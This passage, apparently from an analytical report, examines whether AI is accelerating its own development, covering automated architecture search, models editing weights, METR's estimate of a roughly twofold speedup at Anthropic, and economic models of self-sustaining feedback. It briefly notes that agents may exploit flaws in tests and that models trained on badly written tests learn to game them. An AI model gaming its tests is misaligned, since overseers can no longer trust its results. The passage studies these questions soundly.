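Scale also complicates the claim that algorithms keep improving. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, a company that trains the same Transformer design with more computation every year will appear to make algorithmic progress even if it invents nothing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but would show no gain relative to an ordinary Transformer.

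Recursive self-improvement may produce better algorithms before there are enough chips to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which an improved algorithm raises a model's capabilities only if there is enough training computation to exploit it. In that case, automated researchers could suddenly produce much better algorithms, but most of the benefit would arrive only as fast as companies built data centers.

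### Programs that design architectures

People have automated architecture design before. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to propose designs for others, and reinforcement learning to reward proposals that scored well. Their search for an image classifier trained 12,800 designs, on up to 800 GPUs at a time. Researchers called the method neural architecture search, and for a few years they published many variations on it.

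In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing model designs at random, with the same shortcuts for saving computation, did about as well as leading search methods on two standard benchmarks. People had already restricted the search to sensible building blocks, so almost any combination worked fairly well. A search limited to those blocks could not have produced the Transformer, because they didn't include attention.

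ASI-Arch removed the fixed list by having language models write the architecture as code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes a loop in which one agent studies summaries of past designs, proposes a new one and implements it. Another agent trains and tests the design, and a third analyzes the result. A shared record keeps the lessons for the next round. The system screens many designs with little compute, then checks the promising ones more carefully.

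The same paper explains why architecture is an unusually hard target for an agent. The literature is small and specialized, so language models learn little about it. One mistake in a large codebase can silently corrupt training. Testing a design requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive and gives the agent a chance to exploit flaws in the test.

The first version of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reported 1,773 experiments, which used 20,000 GPU-hours and yielded 106 record-setting designs. All 106 were forms of linear attention, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Critics thought the title claimed far too much, and the paper now has a different one.

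One design in 17 counted as a success, which is a high rate if each success is a real discovery but unsurprising if most are small variations on a good starting point. The 20,000 GPU-hours average about 11 per experiment, far too few to test a design near frontier scale. The history of neural architecture search suggests a fairer test, which would make the same number of random changes to the same starting design and then train the best designs from both groups with much more compute.

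### Writing the weights directly

A stranger possibility is that an AI could skip training and write a network's weights itself. On November 2, 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post reporting that GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks. In a single reply, without using tools or training the network, GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps.

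Breakout was Astra's best result by a wide margin. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that in two other games, Seaquest and Asterix, Astra's networks beat opponents trained for 100 million steps but lost to those trained for 500 million.

The post's most relevant result for self-improvement involves a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The edit mostly let the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than teaching it mathematics. The model's main problem was that it got stuck in loops. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the length limit, and afterward 33% did.

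Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which used a different edit to raise the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Claude made the model's choice of words more random and changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The extra randomness, which has much the same effect as a setting users can change, alone produced about a third of the gain. None of Claude's edits improved another small model that rarely looped.

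Kundu also found that every game or control network that Claude wrote or repaired, apart from its Go player, used a method already in textbooks. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, takes the MIT study as a sign that Sutton's Bitter Lesson will soon reach AI research, with models reworking their own weights without human involvement. But translating a known method into weights looks more like the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against. It works for Breakout because someone can state a good strategy in a few lines, but developers train models because nobody can do that for general reasoning.

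Reading weights may also take less understanding than it appears to. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers and asked what they had learned to recognize. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but took its class labels from famous datasets. It mistook a satellite photo classifier for one trained on animals and labeled an output "frog" when that output responded most to trees. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a familiar network, Claude still found the right groups but gave every class the wrong name. Ahmed didn't test whether Claude could edit weights, but he points out that a successful edit may come from search instead of understanding.

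Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, came closer to self-improvement by letting an open model with 27 billion parameters read its own weights, write new values and test itself on practice problems. The model couldn't train, and it wasn't allowed to edit the output layer or do simple rescaling, which ruled out the shortcuts Claude had used. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, again partly because fewer answers hit the length limit. Smaller models in the same family failed, and one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

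Fan and colleagues call this a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement and stress that accuracy rose and never fell over eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit. The sessions were closer to eight attempts at one improvement than to eight successive improvements. A test of recursion would start each session from the model edited in the previous one and check whether it had become better at editing.

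None of these experiments changed an architecture. The networks kept their layers and connections, and only the numbers inside them changed.

### Easier targets than architecture

Training code is a much easier target, because an agent can measure its speed in minutes and check that the results haven't changed. Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. In less than a year, Claude went from a 3-times speedup to a 52-times speedup in Anthropic's test. Meta already does something similar with KernelEvolve, a system described in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026). It uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Meta uses these kernels to run the models that choose advertisements.

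Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can improve AI: through code, better training data, and large numbers of agents working together.

Self-improvement through training data increasingly relies on reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them. A model can write thousands of programming tasks, each with its own tests, for its successor to practice on. If the tasks resemble AI research, the successor could become much better at improving AI. But a model that practices on badly written tests will learn to exploit them, and this could go unnoticed.

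Using more agents doesn't require a new model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. On that estimate, a laboratory that can afford 100 agents today could run 400 of the same agents next year for the same money. The extra agents would help most with tasks that many agents can do separately, such as trying different settings, and least with choosing which problem to work on.

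| Target | Time to test a change | What a success gives the improver |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minutes to hours | Immediate help for the current model |
| Training code | Minutes to hours | More training or experiments for the same money |
| Data and environments | Hours to weeks | A successor with more practice at chosen skills |
| Architecture | Minutes for a small model, months at full scale | A successor that learns more from the same computation |
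| Chips | Minutes in simulation, years to reach data centers | More computation for the same money |
| Biology | Days to years | Usually nothing directly |

Chips are the slowest AI target to improve because a factory has to make each new design, although the early stages of design are speeding up. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that propose new chip designs and build models to estimate how well they would perform, doing in minutes what might take people months.

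An improver that sought the quickest returns would probably start with scaffolds and training code, then move on to data, and then to architecture. Architecture could come earlier if someone found a reliable way to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, because architectural changes seem to offer the biggest single gains.

### The case for domain science

People want AI mainly for what it can do outside AI. A cure for a disease is valuable even if it doesn't speed up AI training, and the governments and companies that pay for computing power may not be willing to wait for such results while AI is used to improve AI.

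Advances in domain science can also help AI improve itself. Materials research could lead to better chips, and energy research could ease the shortage of electricity for data centers. Mathematics can help soonest, as with AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication. Benefits from materials and energy research take longer because they depend on factories and power stations, which take years to build.

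Revenue is probably a quicker route from domain science to better AI. A company that sells a useful drug-discovery system can spend the revenue on its next training run, even if the model learns nothing about AI research from the biology.

The two targets can also overlap. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that it formed a biology group in spring 2026, with one team responsible for everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. Results from the laboratory could therefore make the next Claude a better biologist, though they would not necessarily make it better at improving AI.

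### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

The group announced its first discovery on September 23. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found an odd arrangement of short DNA repeats next to the gene for a known enzyme and a second gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

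If all the agents ran the whole time, the search took almost 20,000 agent-hours. Hindustan Times reports that the same work would take an expert weeks or months, which is a few hundred hours. The agents seem to have succeeded through the volume of their work, much as Karpathy's agent did, although spotting the repeats required more than counting genes.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at its center, which copies RNA into DNA, but Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein. People did all the laboratory experiments, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic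 released.

Four days later, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputed how independent the discovery was. His group had reportedly studied the system for four years without publishing. He says in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work.

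This weakens the case as evidence of discovery, but it doesn't prove that Claude used the Copenhagen findings. The repeats are visible in the DNA, so two groups that examined the same enzymes could both notice them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a Stanford team independently described a similar system. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but that covers only what they told the agents, and a model can also pick up ideas from its training data. To settle the matter, someone would have to search that data for the Copenhagen group's conversations and check the agents' logs.

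The case also shows that the speed of laboratory work still limits much of biology. The search took less than a day, but finding out what the system does will probably take much longer, and so would turning it into a treatment.

### Where discovery has sped up so far

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of pace in many public records of algorithmic progress. It found a rather different pattern from the one we would expect if AI were already better at improving AI than at anything else.

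| Field | Change in pace by August 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Sharp acceleration | OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026 |
| Mathematics | Some acceleration, hard to measure | AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026 |
| Optimization | No clear acceleration | One change to the chess program Stockfish credits a language model, for a 0.6% speedup |

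The optimization records covered seven problems, including training a small language model quickly, training an image classifier, compressing text and multiplying matrices. In the language-model competition, AI had contributed five records but only a small share of the progress. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the image classifier's training time by about 23%, a respectable but not unusual step in that competition's history.

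This is a problem for the argument from fast feedback, because optimization has some of the best verifiers. An independent tester plays 20,000 games between each new version of Stockfish and a fixed opponent, yet the program hasn't improved any faster. Quick, reliable tests may be necessary for rapid automated progress, but they are evidently not enough.

One explanation METR offers is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is that some problems suit language models better. It may also matter that old software contains many bugs nobody has looked for, while experts have spent years removing wasted milliseconds from these competition records. The vulnerability figures need some caution, because the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number disclosed.

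Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined a large archive of research papers and found that AI research had grown fastest. Papers across the archive did not contain more results than before, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on open research so far may be more research about language models. That would be a kind of AI-first outcome, though research about language models doesn't necessarily help anyone build better ones.

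The public record is least informative about AI development itself, the target that matters most for self-improvement. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that improved the efficiency of the company's text generation by more than 15%, but this gain would not appear in any of METR's seven records. Anthropic limits how much its public models can help with frontier AI development, so outsiders who enter these competitions may be using weaker tools than the company's own researchers. A laboratory that found a much better architecture would also have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

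## How rapid self-improvement is measured and how fast it is now

Suppose an AI system doubles in capability in 12 months. How fast it progresses after that depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before (say, 0.8 times as long), the same time, or more time (say, 1.25 times as long).

| Doublings completed | Capability compared with the start | Months elapsed, ratio 0.8 | Months elapsed, ratio 1.0 | Months elapsed, ratio 1.25 |
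|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 21.6 | 24 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 times | 29.3 | 36 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 32 times | 40.3 | 60 | 98.5 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 53.6 | 120 | 399 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 59.3 | 240 | 4,115 |

In the slowest case, the twentieth doubling arrives after 343 years. In the fastest, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the total never passes 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario has the same form, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

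No physical process could keep speeding up like that. The eighth doubling would have to take two and a half months, which is less than a large training run can take. The fiftieth would take about nine minutes, not enough for two of autoresearch's five-minute experiments. Chips perform a limited number of operations per second, each operation uses electricity and gives off heat, and more chips have to come from factories. The ratio would eventually have to rise above 0.8, and the practical effect depends on how many doublings happen before it does.

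The three paths are also hard to tell apart early on, because few benchmarks are precise enough to detect the differences. After two years, capability would have grown 4.9 times on the fastest path, 4 times on the middle one and 3.5 times on the slowest.

### What sets the length of the next doubling

Because capability has no natural unit, it helps to start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computation. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight coauthors build their economic model around this quantity in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

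They measure each influence as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Efficiency affects the rate of further improvement in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, which is the direct effect. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. The total elasticity, *E*, adds the two together:

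*E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)*

When efficiency doubles, the amount of improvement per month is multiplied by 2^*E*. But the next doubling has to add twice as much as the last one, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^*E*, or 2^(1 − *E*), times as long. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, *E* is about 1.32, and if it takes 1.25 times as long, *E* is about 0.68. When *E* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

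All of this assumes that the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with *E* above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, because it would continue without adding either. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, and progress stayed steady only because companies kept spending more on research. For *E* to exceed 1, AI has to make up the difference through the second loop, and even fully automated research would not guarantee that.

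Computing power matters because *E* can change. A more capable AI researcher proposes more experiments, but the extra capability helps less if there are no spare chips to run them on. Suppose the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 0.8 for the first four doublings and 1.25 after that. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, then 7.7, 9.6 and 12. The first four would look like the start of an explosion, but three doublings later the pace would be back where it began.

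Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Some parts have little room to improve. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Data could also run short, although AI systems may supply some of it by building training environments.

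Revenue from more capable models can relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the one through better algorithms, and it could run into limits on electricity, investment or public tolerance for data centers.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To put numbers on the model, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

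1. **Return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while the staff and chips devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Doubling the research effort therefore buys about one doubling of efficiency.
2. **Effect on capability.** Across past models, a doubling of training computation goes with about 4.5 more ECI points. They assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same.
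3. **Effect on research.** For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double the research effort. That comes to about 15% more research productivity per ECI point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and the paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening, and it doesn't rule out such an acceleration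 in the near future.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency across all of AI development grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% gain would already exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

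A model could improve quickly at making training code more efficient, because a computer can check the result, but only slowly at work that is harder to check. The self-improvement loop requires only the first kind of capability, so AI could speed up its own development for a while with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The inputs to this calculation are poor mainly because AI companies keep the relevant data private, though Anthropic let METR see much of its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside examination of whether the self-improvement loop is speeding up inside a company.

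According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computation used in training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

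The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, and Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

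The public models show only part of the speedup. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. Those unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the public models alone could be read that way.

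Even so, METR has measured only two rates, one before October 2025 and one after. These are consistent with either continuing acceleration or a single step up to a faster, steady pace, and we would need to know which it is to find the ratio between successive doublings. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, and it lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

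### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If we simply divide up the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of it and everything else for about 0.2, so Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. (In reality the causes probably multiply one another, so the division is only a rough guide.)

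The 80% figure is METR's judgment after weighing several kinds of evidence, not the result of an experiment. METR reached it largely by ruling out other explanations and checking whether what remained was plausible. It is confident that faster growth in training computation, the obvious alternative, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and a smaller part since. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Lorica (2026) also describes the estimate as tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

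An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without any help from AI in the research. Reasoning models were already common by October 2025, when METR's baseline ends, so they can't easily explain the later speedup by themselves. But people at Anthropic could have had another good idea that sped up progress in a similar way, and outsiders would have no way to see it.

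METR's staff may well have seen it, since their data included a record of which employees contributed which advances. The public can't check, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential and used that right extensively. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine what they had seen.

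Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

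*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

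The number matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

So far, AI has sped up Anthropic's research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

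### Why other measures are weaker

METR's index at least measures how good the finished models are. Most figures AI companies publish measure something earlier in the process, such as how much code people produce or how productive they feel.

Claude's share of Anthropic's code doesn't show how fast the company is progressing, and the amount of code is only slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. The Decoder reports that the company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Agents can also write wordy code, as Karpathy complained.

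Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR thinks the eightfold increase in code is still evidence that researchers have become more productive. Suppose researchers once spent half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if code became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that they have found ways to use extra code in place of other work. Using standard economic models of this kind, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He makes the strong assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

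In a March 2026 survey, 130 Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by a median of four. By October, employees using the best internal model were reporting a multiple of about 12 in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

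In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticized its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging their own speedup. METR (2026) separately surveyed technical workers about value as well as speed, because producing a chart in a tenth of the time gains little if nobody needed the chart. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become harder to run. METR has paid developers $50 an hour to do some of their own tasks with AI and others without it, assigned at random. By February 2026, more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI probably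 helps most, so it would tend to underestimate the benefit.

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold gain in people's speed would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Its author guessed in the spring that people were really only about 1.55 times as fast. METR's later figures imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast by October, close to Redwood Research's estimate for a fourfold gain. Either people's speed rose quickly over the summer or the guess was too low.

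**The "leads" index.** In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This measures who does the work, not how quickly or well they do it. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without changing the overall pace if those tasks were never the slow ones. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and models may be no better than people at judging their own contributions.

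### Full automation in 2027?

Some of the shortest timelines nevertheless rely on the index. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from it to predict that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the work could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. thezvi quotes him and suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

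A straight line through Anthropic's two figures gives roughly Todd's dates. It rises 25 percentage points every six months, passing 75% in August 2027 and reaching 100% in February 2028. But two points are too few to determine which curve is right. The use of new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, and one through the same points could reach 90% as early as February 2027. Another curve through them could level off at 60% if the remaining tasks turned out to be much harder.

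But people who expect automation soon have better reasons than the line. The pace at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, and METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months. Forecasters have also tended to be too cautious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

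The companies' forecasts are slightly later than Todd's. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Both companies have an interest in appearing close, although Anthropic's redactions suggest it is also willing to hide some of the evidence.

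The case is weakest at the step from leading work to doing it alone. Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that Claude completed without people. Full automation would also require the research judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing, and a rising share of easier tasks doesn't show that this judgment is improving. METR is not confident that bottlenecks are absent, since its view of them changed several times as it received more data.

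### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam makes the most detailed argument on the other side, in a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He estimates that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, superhuman performance in areas where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, and eventually AI that improves itself without people. But he thinks each round of improvement will face diminishing returns, and that a runaway process would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

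Much of Naam's evidence concerns the gap between benchmarks and real research. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam would have expected about four hours from GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores. Fully automated research would have to complete many such tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks.

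This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research program alone, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, which doesn't require AI to work alone. A model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. Dean Ball would call that weak recursion, but it could sustain itself if each new model helped researchers sufficiently more than the last one did.

METR's report changes some of what Naam relied on:

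- **The pace of progress.** This changes most. Naam worked from public information, and METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI.
- **Diminishing returns.** METR saw no strong sign of them, which counts against Naam. But it has little confidence in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.
- **Autonomy.** METR agrees with Naam that AI mostly assists people, although it expects autonomous work to matter more soon.
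- **OpenAI's research tasks.** METR studied a different company, so these figures stand.

A faster pace doesn't by itself refute Naam's estimate, which is about how strongly each gain in capability adds to the next. The threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough way to compare the two. The table below spreads several possible gains in research productivity over the same 16 ECI points and compares each result with the 15% per point that the loop needs.

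| Gain in research productivity from AI | Where the figure comes from | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Top of Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.7% | About 9 times |
| 1.7 times | METR's pace, counting only AI's share | 3.4% | About 4.5 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey in March | 9% | About 1.7 times |
| 12 times | Slack polls in October | 17% | Already strong enough |

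Naam's range of 5 to 10 corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. METR's result falls just outside that range, so by this comparison his estimate looks slightly too pessimistic. The true shortfall could well be smaller than 4.5, because extra research effort usually brings less than proportional progress, and a pace 1.7 times as fast therefore probably took more than 1.7 times the effort. It could also be larger than 4.5, because Anthropic's newest models score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spreading the same gain over more points means a smaller gain per point.

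The last row is weak evidence that the explosion has begun, because it relies on the polls METR trusted least. The table shows that most of the disagreement is about how many times more productive AI has made research. If the figure is below 2, the loop is far from an explosion, but if it is 4 or more, a modest improvement might be enough to start one.

### More attempts or better ideas?

We could measure the pace exactly and still not know how AI is producing it. Suppose a laboratory got 30 improvements from 1,000 experiments last year and gets 90 improvements this year. It may have run 3,000 experiments with the same success rate, or 1,000 experiments with ideas that were three times as likely to work. In both cases, the models would improve equally fast and the AECI would rise by the same amount.

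A laboratory with better ideas can speed up on the same chips, while one that relies on more attempts needs more chips for each speedup and will run out of easy improvements.

Code output mostly measures the number of attempts. One commenter on Kwa's post said his team could test more product ideas for less money, but found good ones about as often as before. The staff surveys combine the number of attempts with their quality. So does the "leads" index, because Claude can lead a project by running a hundred mediocre experiments or by choosing one good one.

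Anthropic has one measure that comes closer, which compares Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. That is some evidence of better judgment. But choosing what to do next within an existing project is easier than choosing the project, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mostly at choosing the project.

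Cunningham and colleagues model the total research done by AI agents as the computing power available to run them, multiplied by an adjustment for how capable each one is. Older estimates imply that raising the agents' score by one ECI point helps about as much as having 16% to 35% more computing power to run them. If that is right, doubling the number of agents does as much for research as raising each one's score by about two to five points. The data are poor, and the estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and models, so it could easily be wrong.

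A laboratory could measure the difference directly by recording how many experiments it runs, how many succeed and who proposed each one. It would also need to adjust for difficulty, since success rates can fall because the easy problems are gone, or rise because agents pick safe ones. A randomized trial would give clearer evidence. Some teams would get twice the usual number of agents, running last year's model, and others would get the usual number, running this year's model. Both groups would have the same chips for experiments. If the second group made more progress, the likely reason would be better ideas or better judgment.
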